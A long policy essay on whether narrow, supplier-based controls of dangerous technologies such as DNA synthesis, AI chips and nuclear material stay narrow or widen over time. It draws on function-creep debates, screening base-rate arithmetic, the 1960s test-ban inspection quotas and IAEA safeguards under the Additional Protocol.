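Where an input isn't scarce, a government can place duties on the firms that supply it. There are usually far fewer suppliers than users, and a supplier can refuse an order or build a limit into a product without the police watching the customer. In *The Future of Violence*, Wittes and Blum (2015) apply this approach to networked computers, biotechnology and robotics, which they think are giving individuals the power to do harm on a scale that only states once could. According to American University's *Book Review*, they would require firms that make and distribute components to include safety features against malicious or careless use, much as carmakers have to fit airbags. They would also set liability standards for software, so that manufacturers shared the risk with users.

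In an earlier essay, *Innovation's Darker Future*, Wittes (2010) imagined a graduate student who recreates smallpox in a university laboratory and spreads it by infecting himself. In this scenario, the government responds by requiring DNA synthesis machines to record their own use and report attempts to make suspicious sequences. Wittes predicted that responsibility for security would spread to "thousands of private sector and university actors", because they do most of the research and hold most of the equipment.

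Wittes and Blum, however, want the state to have more surveillance powers in addition to relying on intermediaries. They compare networked technology to the Roman roads, which robbers also used until Rome sent out patrols, and they defend airport screening on the ground that it lets people travel safely. In the smallpox story, the government also starts watching the enormous number of people who have access to synthesis equipment. It does so because the materials for biological weapons are, in Wittes's words, "neither scarce nor expensive", so a duty on suppliers would catch only some plotters. Their work gives good support for regulating suppliers but only weak support for the claim that this is enough.

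The case is stronger where the supplier sells something scarce. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable AI model, and the companies that rent out computing power would confirm the notification before granting access. It cites as precedents airlines, which check passenger lists, and banks, which verify identities. Those precedents are less reassuring about how many people would be checked, because airlines and banks check every customer. The Board's suggestion that the duty should at first apply only to large training runs would keep the AI version narrow. Developers could still evade a national scheme by renting computers in another country.

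### If the scarce thing becomes common

The most serious objection, which Sastry and colleagues raise against their own proposal, is that scarcity may not last. If regulators keep their promise to leave ordinary hardware alone while training becomes cheaper, more AI capabilities, including some dangerous ones, will become possible on computers that nobody is watching.

A hypothetical example shows how little a stricter limit would help. Suppose a dangerous result takes 1,000 units of some input today, the law covers anyone who buys more than 10 units, and technical progress halves the amount required every year. After about six years and eight months, 10 units will be enough, and someone seeking that result can buy them without being covered by the law. Lowering the limit to 5 units gains the government one more year, but it also brings in everyone who buys between 5 and 10 units for ordinary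 reasons. Each further year requires halving the limit again, so the control cannot stay both narrow and effective for long.

Sastry and colleagues reply that the aim may be to influence when a capability spreads, and to whom, even if nobody can stop it. As long as more computing power keeps producing better AI, the most capable models will probably belong to a few developers whom regulators can reach. Society could use those models to prepare defences before weaker but still dangerous ones become common. The 1946 consultants were similarly modest, wanting arrangements likely to stay valid for "the next decade or two" and flexible enough to change afterwards.

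A delay is valuable if somebody uses it to look for a defence and if one exists. Bostrom also favours speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because a smaller and cheaper process would remove one of the main barriers to making a bomb. But he points out that delay doesn't solve the problem where protection is much harder to develop than destruction, or where the attacker keeps the advantage even after both technologies have matured. In those cases, society again has to choose between accepting the danger and watching far more people when the delay ends.

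Restrictions that delay attackers can also slow defenders. Wittes argues that the best protection against engineered disease is good public health and more of the same basic research that makes attacks possible, so restrictions that impede biologists could make people less safe overall. Restricting chips creates less of a conflict, since a regulator can refuse them to one project and grant them to another.

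The consultants of 1946 expected that new discoveries might one day force the Authority to control other materials. They were reassured that adding a material to a working system would be far easier than setting up the original system. Anyone who fears that narrow controls will grow would see that ease as the danger.

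## The argument that narrow controls grow

The strongest form of the widening claim can be true even if inspectors could find every hidden violation by tracking one scarce material. They would still need trained staff, records and a law that obliges people to answer their questions. All of these are useful for other purposes, and reusing them takes much less effort than creating them did.

The claim requires only that controls widen more often than they narrow, not that every control grows. Even a small yearly risk matters, because controls on weapons have to last for a very long time. If a control had a 2 per cent chance each year of acquiring an unrelated purpose, it would have about a 45 per cent chance of acquiring at least one within 30 years.

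### How a control could widen

Records are the easiest thing to reuse. Suppose a regulator spends $20 million on a register of everyone who buys AI chips, and the tax office could recover $1 million by searching it for undeclared income. That gain would not have justified building the register, but once it exists, a search might cost $10,000, and refusing one looks wasteful. An essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that algorithmic systems normally work this way because the ability to add functions is one of their core features. How much this matters for domain control depends on what the records contain. Almost any agency could use a list of customers and payments, but a count of fuel rods wouldn't help a tax inspector.

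The people who run a control also have reasons to ask for it to be expanded. A chip inspectorate that finds no violations for five years has to justify its staff to the finance ministry, and a new duty to look for smugglers would help. Busy inspectors are more likely to complain about the limits on their powers. Naarttijärvi, in his Verfassungsblog essay, describes "safeguard rollbacks" in Sweden, where legislators accepted a power because it came with strict limits and later loosened them because they made the power less effective. For example, the security service at first needed particular reasons to assume that a specific person would commit a serious crime. Reviewers found that this test was hard to meet, and from 2015 a weaker suspicion was enough for people connected to a dangerous organisation.

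Failures also tend to expand controls. After an attack, investigators ask which extra power would have caught the attacker, and they can usually name one. Powers that are too broad seldom prompt an inquiry, because the innocent people in the files don't know they are there. Missed violations mostly deepen the scrutiny of those already inspected, as they did at the IAEA in the 1990s. But if the attacker had no connection to anything the inspectors were watching, the obvious remedy is to watch more people. Innes thought control could also spread without any specific failure, in response to vague fears about security.

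Emergency powers can also become permanent. The economist Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) describes a "ratchet effect" in American government. Government grows sharply in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not all the way back, so the next crisis starts from a higher level. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, summarises the book as arguing that a series of national crises eroded the traditional barriers to government growth, and that ideology played a part.

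Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Government Growth* says that wartime powers tended to survive in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. It gives the example of New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War. A 2023 post on the law blog Balkinization notes that most threats don't end suddenly, so there may never be a day when everyone agrees that the emergency is over.

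The people who set up a control do not choose who will run it later. In 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency at the Mexican border to get money for a wall that Congress had been unwilling to fund. The legal scholar Paul Gowder explains that the declaration was supposed to activate existing statutory powers to redirect money from other budgets. In *Back to Good*, Weitzman (2021) calls the emergency a pretext. If a new government can use an old power this way, the power's reach can change without anyone amending the law.

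### Whether there is a ratchet at all

Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, discuss whether American courts should give the government more leeway in an emergency. Civil libertarians say courts shouldn't, partly because the government would keep the extra power afterwards. Posner and Vermeule reject this ratchet theory. They argue that nobody has identified a political equivalent of the catch that stops a mechanical ratchet from turning back. A legislature that voted for a power can vote to remove it.

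Posner and Vermeule also think the ratchet theory makes implausible assumptions about the people who consent to the new powers. Legislators who expected a power to outlast the emergency would weigh that against it when they voted, and could insist on an end date. Powers would keep accumulating only if legislators made the same mistake in every crisis. Posner and Vermeule think long-term changes in technology and population are a more plausible cause of the rise of executive power, and they accuse their opponents of ignoring possible trends in the other direction, such as the rise of individual rights.

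Budget data only partly support the ratchet. Econlib's *Government Spending* points out that a spending ratchet cannot explain why American government spending was stable for a long period before 1929, or why it grew steadily after 1953. Employment figures are no clearer. According to the Independent Institute, the federal government had 1.9 million employees in January 1950 and 3 million in June 2024, but the population more than doubled in that time, so the number of federal employees per person fell. State and local employment grew much faster. This evidence does little to weaken the claim that controls widen, because an agency can search a register for a new purpose without hiring anyone.

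Some controls may also shrink. Most research on how policies affect their own political support has looked at programmes that build support and so endure or expand. Jacobs and Weaver (2015), in *When Policies Undo Themselves*, examine how a policy can instead undermine itself and make a major change of direction more likely. For instance, an inspection scheme that delayed every delivery of chips by a month would give every buyer a reason to lobby against it.

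Sweden's history supports both sides of the argument. After the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the terrorist wiretapping act to Swedish citizens and decided against it. A second inquiry soon rejected wider preventive surveillance, although it knew that terrorism was not declining. The limit that legislators had set in the early 1970s lasted until 2007. But when the government went beyond that limit, it cited the old act as a precedent for the new powers. Bradley (2013) describes the general worry that a power accepted in an emergency may create a precedent that distorts the law in normal times. A narrow control can apparently set such a precedent even after staying narrow for more than thirty years.

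There is also some evidence of a mechanism that makes expanded powers hard to reverse. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a US president can declare an emergency alone, and Congress could originally end it by a majority vote in both houses. The Supreme Court ruled out such legislative vetoes in its 1983 *Chadha* decision. As Weitzman explains, ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes two-thirds of each house, enough to override a veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the border emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the attempt to override him failed.

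This power is clearly easier to start than to stop. It answers the objection that no mechanism exists, but only for laws built this way, and the mechanism may not even be the main reason American emergencies persist. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dead Letter, Live Practice* (2025), written by a campaigner for emergency powers reform, argues that Congress had failed to use its veto effectively even before the Court removed it. If so, legislators may leave a power in place simply because ending it is nobody's priority.

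In *No Reason to Believe*, Cole (2008) gives another reason to doubt that powers will shrink as readily as they grow. He argues that because people rely so heavily on the executive for security, they should be sceptical of its ability to give liberty enough weight, and courts should not simply defer to it. His argument applies to any inspectorate that judges for itself whether it still needs its powers.

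Posner and Vermeule also argue that ratchets might not be bad. *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004), their reply to the law professor Mark Tushnet, credits American emergencies with the abolition of slavery, social security, labour regulation and the income tax. They argue that a crisis can free a country from an unjust status quo. These are good examples of beneficial change, but they are awkward for anyone who denies the ratchet, because a crisis brought about each change and it lasted into peacetime. Posner and Vermeule can still deny that such changes all go in one direction, or that they are usually for the worse.

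In *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, Vermeule (2008) later studied three terrorism statutes, two American and one British, to examine the worry that frightened legislators give the executive unlimited authority. He accepts that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, and asks the narrower question of whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. That question covers only the original grant of powers. Even if legislators granted exactly the right powers, officials could still use them for something else years later.

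### Creep or learning

Koops complains that writers on function creep are unclear about what is wrong with it. People often welcome a new use for an old system and call it innovation. Koops thinks function creep differs from innovation largely because it happens without open debate.

A clerk who searches the register of chip buyers to find out what a friend's competitor has bought is breaking the law, and the remedy is to enforce it. If parliament holds a public debate and then lets customs officers use the register against smugglers, the change is lawful and public. A ministry might also lawfully let every police force search the register through a regulation it describes as a technical update. That fits Koops's definition much better than the parliamentary vote does.

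Some would describe the vote as learning, because the people who design a control cannot foresee everything. Posner and Vermeule give the example of airline security before September 2001, which was based on the assumptions that hijackers were unwilling to die and unable to fly an aircraft. The attacks showed that both assumptions were false and that better security was worth far more than people had thought. A legislature that extended its controls afterwards might simply have been reassessing their benefits and drawbacks. If nobody could extend a control, its designers' mistakes would remain.

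But a public vote doesn't prove that legislators have learned anything. Swedish legislators passed their surveillance laws openly, but Naarttijärvi found that they kept repeating, almost word for word, an old judgement that records of who called whom were much less sensitive than the calls themselves. In the 1960s those records listed numbers dialled from a landline. By the time of his study they could show where a person's phone had been from minute to minute. Posner and Vermeule report Tushnet's worry that politicians exploit the public's biases during a crisis to get policies they already wanted. They reply that politicians use such tricks in normal times too, for good purposes as well as bad.

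The distinction between creep and learning is of limited use to someone deciding whether to accept a control today. A citizen might support the chip register solely because it leaves ordinary computer owners alone. If parliament later extends it to them after an exemplary debate, the extension is legitimate, but the citizen no longer has a reason to support the register. The widening claim is a prediction about where controls end up, and it can be true even if every extension was justified.

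### What would settle it

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often controls widen. Suppose a country has 100 controls, 20 of which have widened. Journalists and scholars write about 18 of those 20, because the story is alarming, but about only 6 of the other 80. Someone who reads everything they publish will find 24 cases and conclude that three-quarters of controls widen, when only a fifth do.

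A fair test would begin with a complete list, such as every law passed between 1970 and 2000 that gave officials inspection or reporting powers over a particular technology. Researchers would take a random sample and record each control's original purposes, the agencies with access to its data, the people it covered and its safeguards, then record the same details as they stood ten and twenty years later. The sample would have to include controls that were later repealed, or it would miss the clearest cases of contraction. Researchers would also need to separate deepening from spillover, and unlawful uses from those a legislature approved. Unlawful uses would be the hardest to count because officials have reason to hide them.

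If many more controls had gained unrelated purposes than had lost them, that would support the claim that controls widen. A comparison with ordinary regulations would still be useful, because legislatures eventually amend most laws, and monitoring powers may be no more likely to grow than building codes. If controls narrowed about as often as they widened, the claim would fail as a general rule, although a particular control could still be risky. The results might also help identify the main cause of widening. If it is the ease of reusing data, controls that hold customer records should widen more often than those that only count materials.

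None of these arguments rests on a study of how narrow controls usually develop, though one may exist. Higgs worked from what his subtitle calls "critical episodes", and Vermeule chose laws that followed major attacks. Naarttijärvi came closer in his 2013 doctoral thesis, for which he read the official papers behind Sweden's surveillance laws from 1945 to 2013. That period includes both the decades when the limits held and the years when they gave way. But he followed the powers of one security service in one country, so his work cannot show how controls on uranium or chips usually develop.

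A complete survey is possible in principle. In a different field, for example, the legal scholar Dov Fox (2014) examined every American case and statute that invoked the state's interest in "potential life" and found that lawmakers and judges used the phrase for four separate concerns.

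## How reliable detection has to be

A control can stay narrow only if narrow monitoring catches enough violations. How many it must catch depends on whether the likely violators fear punishment. If they don't, the police have to stop all or nearly all attempts.

### What it takes to deter a state

Suppose a state would gain 10 units of value from a weapons programme that stayed secret, and would lose 30 if inspectors exposed it. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the state gains on average from cheating only when 10 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 30 × *p*, which is when *p* is below 25 per cent. Inspectors who would miss two such programmes out of three could therefore still deter this state. A long programme also gives them several chances to find it. If they have a 20 per cent chance in any one year and the programme takes five years, their chance over the whole period is about 67 per cent.

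If the gain from cheating rises to 270 and the loss stays at 30, *p* has to reach 90 per cent to deter cheating. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) raises this possibility for AI, because a country that expects a large lead to be lasting and decisive has little reason to accept monitoring at all. But some individuals can be quite easy to deter, such as an extortionist who threatens a city for money and wants to be alive and free to spend it.

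Poor monitoring can also tempt states to cheat even if they would rather comply. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that a state may break an agreement because it expects its rivals to break it first. This assumes that governments can tell when a monitoring system is weak, which Baker thinks is likely because experts examine such systems closely.

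No punishment deters the people Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", so the only useful figure for them is the share of attempts that the police stop in time.

### Screening eight billion people

Bostrom's guess of one such person in a million gives 8,000 plotters in a world of 8 billion. Suppose a system examines everybody once, catches 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the error rates of such a system.

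The system catches 7,920 plotters and misses 80. It also flags about 8 million innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct. This surprises many people because the system correctly clears 99.9 per cent of the innocent. They overlook how rare plotters are, a mistake statisticians call the base rate fallacy. *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by the digital-rights group epicenter.works, gives a smaller example of a city of a million people with 100 terrorists, where a system with a 1 per cent error rate flags 99 of the terrorists and 9,999 other people.

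Software that judges events instead of people produces even more false alarms, because each person generates many events. Schneier's *We're Giving Up Privacy and Getting Little in Return* describes an "unrealistically accurate" system for finding terrorist plots that still produces a billion false alarms for each real plot it finds. The police would have to investigate 27 million possible plots a day.

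False alarms do not always make a scheme unworkable, however. If an officer could clear each of the 8 million innocent people in ten minutes by looking through a camera, as the officers in the High-tech Panopticon do, about 167,000 officers could finish in one eight-hour day. That is a small workforce for the whole world, although it would have to repeat the work after every round of screening. The bigger problem is that the officers would also clear some real plotters. If they wrongly cleared one in ten of the plotters they checked, the share caught would fall from 99 to about 89 per cent, and the number missed would rise from 80 to 872.

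The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), which examined American programmes of the time, concluded that identifying terrorists automatically was neither feasible nor desirable as a goal, and that behavioural monitoring could serve at most as a first filter. Similar software works well against credit-card fraud, where companies have orderly databases and improve their methods through constant use. Terrorists are rarer than fraudsters and work hard to look like someone else. Software has improved greatly since 2008, but there are still very few real plots to train it on.

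A system with a miss rate of *m* has a (1 − *m*)<sup>8,000</sup> chance of stopping all 8,000 attempts. For that chance to be 90 per cent, *m* has to be about 1 in 76,000, so the system must catch 99.9987 per cent of plotters. If only 80 people had the skill to try, as Brewer's doubts about their competence might suggest, a miss rate of about 1 in 760 would be enough.

Officials would also struggle to confirm that they had met the stricter figure. To be 95 per cent confident of a miss rate below 1 in 76,000, they would have to stage about 228,000 realistic fake plots and catch every one.

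Whether 80 misses would devastate civilisation depends on the weapon. Bostrom assumes that each order of magnitude is about equally likely, which gives five cases, in which one person could kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Eighty attacks that each killed a million people would kill about 1 per cent of humanity, and eighty that each killed ten million would kill about 10 per cent. Both outcomes are horrifying, but they fall below the 15 per cent that Bostrom counts as the devastation of civilisation. In the other three cases, 80 misses would be far too many. A 99 per cent system would therefore be very useful against the two milder weapons, and "every time" is the right standard only for the three worst.

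### Screening a hundred thousand

Now suppose the weapon needs a scarce input that only 100,000 people can get. With the same error rates, the system gives very different totals.

| | Everyone | People with access |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 8 billion | 100,000 |
| Expected plotters | 8,000 | 0.1 |
| Expected misses | 80 | 0.001 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 8 million | About 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

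The last row doesn't improve, because plotters are just as rare in the smaller group. But a handful of investigators can interview 100 people properly and politely. Most of the gain comes before any screening starts, because a group of 100,000 already has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no plotter. When everybody had access, reaching that level of safety required a miss rate of 1 in 76,000.

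This result assumes that plotters are no more common among people with access than anywhere else, but some would apply for the job to get access. If they were fifty times as common in the group, it would contain five of them on average, and the chance of missing at least one would be about 5 per cent. The table also leaves out anyone who steals the input or makes it secretly. If a million outsiders could do that unobserved, they would include one plotter on average, ten times as many as the table assumes for the group under inspection. Restricting access greatly reduces the number of plotters who must be detected, but only if few people can get around the restriction.

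### Adding more layers

A regulator doesn't have to rely on one detector. It might check orders for equipment, inspect laboratories and pay for tips from staff. If the layers work independently and any one of them is enough to stop a plot, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

where each *p* is one layer's chance of catching the plotter. Three layers that each catch half give 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 87.5 per cent. Baker proposes using three or more layers to inspect AI chips. For a state weighing its chances, 87.5 per cent could be a strong deterrent. To reach a miss rate of 1 in 76,000 with layers this weak, a regulator would need 17 of them.

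Real layers are seldom independent. Suppose one plotter in five inherited old equipment and works alone at home, leaving no orders to check, no registered laboratory to inspect and no colleagues who might talk. All three layers miss these people. If each layer catches 62.5 per cent of the other plotters, it still catches half of the total, but the three together catch only about 76 per cent. Adding more layers of the same kind could never raise that above 80 per cent.

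A determined opponent will look for such gaps. The National Research Council expected terrorists to use encryption, code words and multiple identities. A good false identity could defeat checks on banking, travel and purchases at once. A fourth check is therefore most useful when it depends on something different, such as a physical trace instead of another database.

False alarms also accumulate when any single layer can raise one. Three independent layers that each wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of 8 billion people would flag about 24 million. The same layers applied to 100,000 people would flag about 300.

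### Three inspections or seven

Better instruments can reduce the chance of missing a violation, but someone still has to decide how much risk to accept. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* distinguishes "monitoring", the technical capability, from "verification", which concerns whether that capability is adequate for security. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about adequacy, although the dispute appeared to be about telling earthquakes from nuclear tests.

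The American and Soviet governments both said they wanted to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. In 1960 the Americans proposed inspecting 30 per cent of the unidentified events, which they expected to require about 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. The officials behind this proposal thought it would be enough to deter cheating, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). That August the Soviet Union offered to accept three visits, but it withdrew the offer the following year, according to a chronology in TIME.

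The Americans then lowered their figure without reaching an agreement. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) explained that his government had come down from between 12 and 20 visits to between eight and ten, and hoped for a matching move. Khrushchev replied that he thought inspection generally unnecessary and had offered two or three visits only for the sake of an agreement. By February 1963 the Americans were asking for seven. Daley observes that the final figures, three and seven, reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept and did not come from seismic experts.

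The 1960 estimate shows why scientists couldn't settle the choice between the Soviet and American quotas on technical grounds. If 20 visits covered 30 per cent of the unidentified events, there were about 67 such events a year. With visits chosen at random, a single secret test would have had about a 4 per cent chance of being visited under the Soviet quota and a 10 per cent chance under the American one. In practice, inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites first, which would have raised both figures. Whether either quota was enough depended on how badly a government wanted to test and how much it feared exposure.

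In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, tried to break the impasse by proposing extra visits to the Kurile Islands, which had about 38 per cent of Soviet earthquakes and no important military bases to spy on. He suggested a five-year quota of 15 visits anywhere in the country plus ten in the Kuriles alone. The Soviets would keep their average of three a year for the country as a whole, and the Americans could make up to seven visits in a single year. He thought an annual quota of three visits anywhere and two in the islands would deter secret tests about as well as five visits anywhere.

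But Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections in July 1963, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

The technical fears behind the dispute turned out to be exaggerated. In 1959 an American seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look just like five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s the number had turned out to be about zero. For explosions of that size, even three visits would probably have been more than enough. Smaller tests would still have been a concern, and so would tests in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. One theorist calculated that a cavity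 could weaken the signal by a factor of 300, while a government panel thought a factor of 10 was more likely. Both opponents and supporters of a ban could therefore cite an estimate that favored their side.

Better seismology might not have saved the wider treaty, since Wiesner himself wasn't sure that Khrushchev wanted one. But the dispute does show that demanding more certainty has drawbacks. Daley argues that such demands can reinforce themselves, because more access exposes more secrets, the inspected side then releases less information, and the remaining doubt becomes a reason to demand more access.

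### Making each miss less harmful

Detection and defence can both reduce the expected harm from attacks, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that the police miss and the harm from each miss. Suppose a pathogen would kill 100 million people per release. If defences cut that number by 99 per cent, 80 missed attempts would kill 80 million people. Without the defences, the police would have to raise their catch rate from 99 to 99.99 per cent to get the same expected number of deaths.

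Early detection of an outbreak helps because infections multiply. If cases double every three days, noticing the disease 30 days sooner means facing about a thousandth as many cases. Clean indoor air and protective equipment slow the spread. Suppose each patient would normally infect three others. If air filters halve that number and masks cut the remainder by 40 per cent, each patient infects 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. This can happen even if both measures are imperfect and nobody identifies the attacker.

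Defence can also make deterrence easier. If good hospitals and filters halved the first state's gain from a weapon, from 10 to 5, the chance of exposure needed to deter it would fall from 25 to 14 per cent.

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025), a programmer and a founder of the Ethereum blockchain network, builds a political programme on this idea. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants inventors to speed up technologies that favour defenders without giving more power to a central authority. He rejects the freedom tag because central authorities are often a source of danger too. For example, he notes that governments funded risky virus research that he thinks may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the disease was airborne.

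Buterin illustrates the programme with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Laboratories sequence the virus, and by the next day people can update their pocket air testers to recognise it. Most people rely on the filters already in their buildings. About 60 per cent wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the disease disappears within two months. Thousands of people share their devices' readings, using cryptography to limit what anyone can learn about them. This is still a wide monitoring network, but it detects a virus in the air and does not require monitoring people's plans. The same equipment would work against a natural disease or a laboratory accident, which spying on plotters would not prevent.

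He sets the story 17 years after he wrote it, and he assumes that people have already bought the filters and will follow the advice. Filters would do little against a germ that spreads through food, and nothing against Bostrom's easy nukes. Bostrom thinks there may be no possible defence against nuclear weapons, in which case detection would have to be as reliable as before. Even where a defence is possible, somebody has to finish it before the attack.

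The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that superintelligence might arrive within about six years, too soon for the defences he wants. His first answer is legal liability, including for owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that proved too weak, he would give international bodies the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three such bodies renewed their permission every week, and consumer laptops would be exempt. He doesn't seek a deeper cut, partly because it might mean putting spy chips in ordinary computers.

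## Finding undeclared nuclear work

Nuclear safeguards are the longest real-world test of whether inspectors can find hidden work without watching the public. Inspectors began with an easier job. Under the standard agreement that the IAEA drew up in the early 1970s for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a government lists its nuclear material, and inspectors check that none of it is missing.

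### Counting what a state declares

Inspectors plan their visits around two figures. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material someone would need for a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. A *timeliness goal* is how soon the agency wants to notice that this amount is missing, which depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for noticing a loss |
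|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

These goals are not especially strict. The agency estimates that a well-prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so even a monthly check might come too late.

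The inspectors draw up the same kind of material balance described earlier for scarce inputs. With seals and cameras in place, they don't have to remeasure everything at each visit, and some of the equipment sends its data to analysts elsewhere, as NTI, an American non-profit group, explains.

All this covered only places the state had declared. Routine inspections covered only agreed points inside those facilities. The agency could ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it needed grounds, and it had few ways of learning about undeclared buildings.

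### The buildings next door in Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors went to Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found the declared material in order. In other buildings there, Iraq was developing calutrons, machines that use huge magnets to separate uranium isotopes. It was installing more of them at Tarmiya, a site it had not declared.

After the war the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers in Iraq, and a defector told the Americans about the calutrons. In June 1991 an inspection team caught up with a truck convoy carrying the equipment away and photographed it while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

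Iraq's accounts had balanced because they left out the secret programme. In 1990 Iraq had also begun a crash project to make one bomb, between two inspections, from reactor fuel it had declared to the inspectors. The war interrupted that plan, so nobody found out whether the inspectors would have noticed in time.

The agency could fix part of the problem under its existing agreements, for instance by taking dust samples at declared sites. For the rest, it needed states to consent to new measures, and in 1997 its Board of Governors, the 35 member states that supervise it, approved the model Additional Protocol.

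### The protocol, article by article

Article 2 widens what a state must declare. The state has to report its uranium mines and describe every building on a nuclear site, including its use. It must also report its plans for the next ten years, exports of specialised equipment, and fuel-cycle research, even when the research involves no nuclear material. It lists the workshops that make certain items, such as rotor tubes for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The state also has to make every reasonable effort to find out about and report some private research on enrichment and reprocessing (extracting plutonium from spent fuel).

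Under Article 4, inspectors get "complementary access" to check these declarations. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for another inspection. The article forbids them to verify the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so they cannot routinely check every item. They usually have to let the government explain an inconsistency before requesting access to resolve it.

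Article 5 lets inspectors visit any place on a nuclear site and the other locations the state has declared. The agency can also take environmental samples at any location it chooses in the country, although a state that can't provide access may offer somewhere nearby or another way to settle the question.

Article 6 covers what inspectors may do once inside. The most important new method is the swipe sample. Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample* describes how an inspector wipes a cloth over a surface. A laboratory then looks for individual particles of uranium or plutonium and measures their isotopes. Enrichment leaves particles with a higher proportion of uranium-235 than natural uranium, and these are very hard to clean up. In 2003, samples from the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran contained enriched uranium even though Iran had renovated the building before letting inspectors take them.

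A company that makes reactor parts may worry that inspectors will learn its trade secrets. Article 7 therefore allows "managed access". The host can cover a screen or keep inspectors away from a machine, as long as the inspectors can still get a credible answer to their question.

Inspectors use these powers sparingly. In 2018 they made 183 complementary access visits, about 6 per cent of their 3,011 field verifications, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. The visits averaged fewer than two for each state with a protocol.

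Article 9, the most far-reaching provision on paper, provides for wide-area sampling, in which the agency would collect air, water or soil across a region to find a plant whose location is unknown. This has a sound technical basis for plutonium, because cutting up spent fuel releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that the wind can carry for hundreds of kilometres. Detectors still have to distinguish the new gas from what other countries' plants have already released. Sampling works much less well for centrifuges, which run at low pressure and leak little, and most of the uranium that escapes settles close to the building.

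Cost is a further obstacle. If a sampling station could detect a hidden plant up to 25 km away, it would cover about 2,000 square kilometres, and a country the size of Iran would need more than 800 stations. At $100,000 each per year, they would cost more than $80 million a year, roughly half of the IAEA's regular budget for safeguards worldwide. These figures are illustrative, and a network aimed only at krypton could need far fewer stations.

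The agency cannot use Article 9 until its Board approves the method and the procedures, and the Board does not appear to have done so for any country. The nearest precedent is Iraq in the 1990s, where inspectors used their Security Council powers to take water samples along the Tigris and Euphrates. Even a full network would monitor air and rivers without recording anything about the people who live nearby.

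### From single facilities to the whole state

The protocol gave the agency much more information about each country, and its staff began to plan inspections around the country as a whole. They call this the state-level concept. Previously, two countries with the same type of reactor got much the same inspections. Now the staff ask how each country could obtain a bomb and put most effort into checking the quickest routes.

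The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the method. Analysts list the possible routes, including misusing declared plants and building secret ones. They estimate how long each would take, using a model secret facility with standard processing times. A route of two years or less counts as "near term", and one of five years or more as "long term". Short routes that use separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium get the highest detection targets. To meet those targets, staff then choose which inspections to carry out and which satellite images and other information to study at headquarters.

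Between 2012 and 2014 several states, most insistently Russia, objected that the agency's staff had developed the approach without a clear mandate from the member states. They also feared that judging each country separately would allow political bias, with more lenient treatment for allies of the Western powers, and that the staff would rely on tips from hostile intelligence services. Some suspected that countries that had never accepted the Additional Protocol would end up with similar obligations anyway.

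These worries about deepening were reasonable, because estimating how a government might build a bomb requires much more judgment than counting fuel rods. The agency responded in 2014 with a long supplementary document, in which it confined the differences between states to objective technical factors and promised that the concept would create no new rights or duties. Member states welcomed the clarifications. Russia later helped develop the method, and its experts were among those who advised on how to estimate the length of each route.

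The revised method has mostly not created the predicted burden. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied it to 45 states, all of which already had the protocol and in which the agency had found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. In almost all of them, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell. These results are weak evidence about countries the agency is less sure of, because it is still adapting the method for them. The complaint about intelligence also remains, since a state may have to answer an allegation without knowing who made it.

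### How far the control has grown

The agency used to verify amounts of nuclear material, but it now evaluates a country's entire nuclear capability, including firms that never handle uranium.

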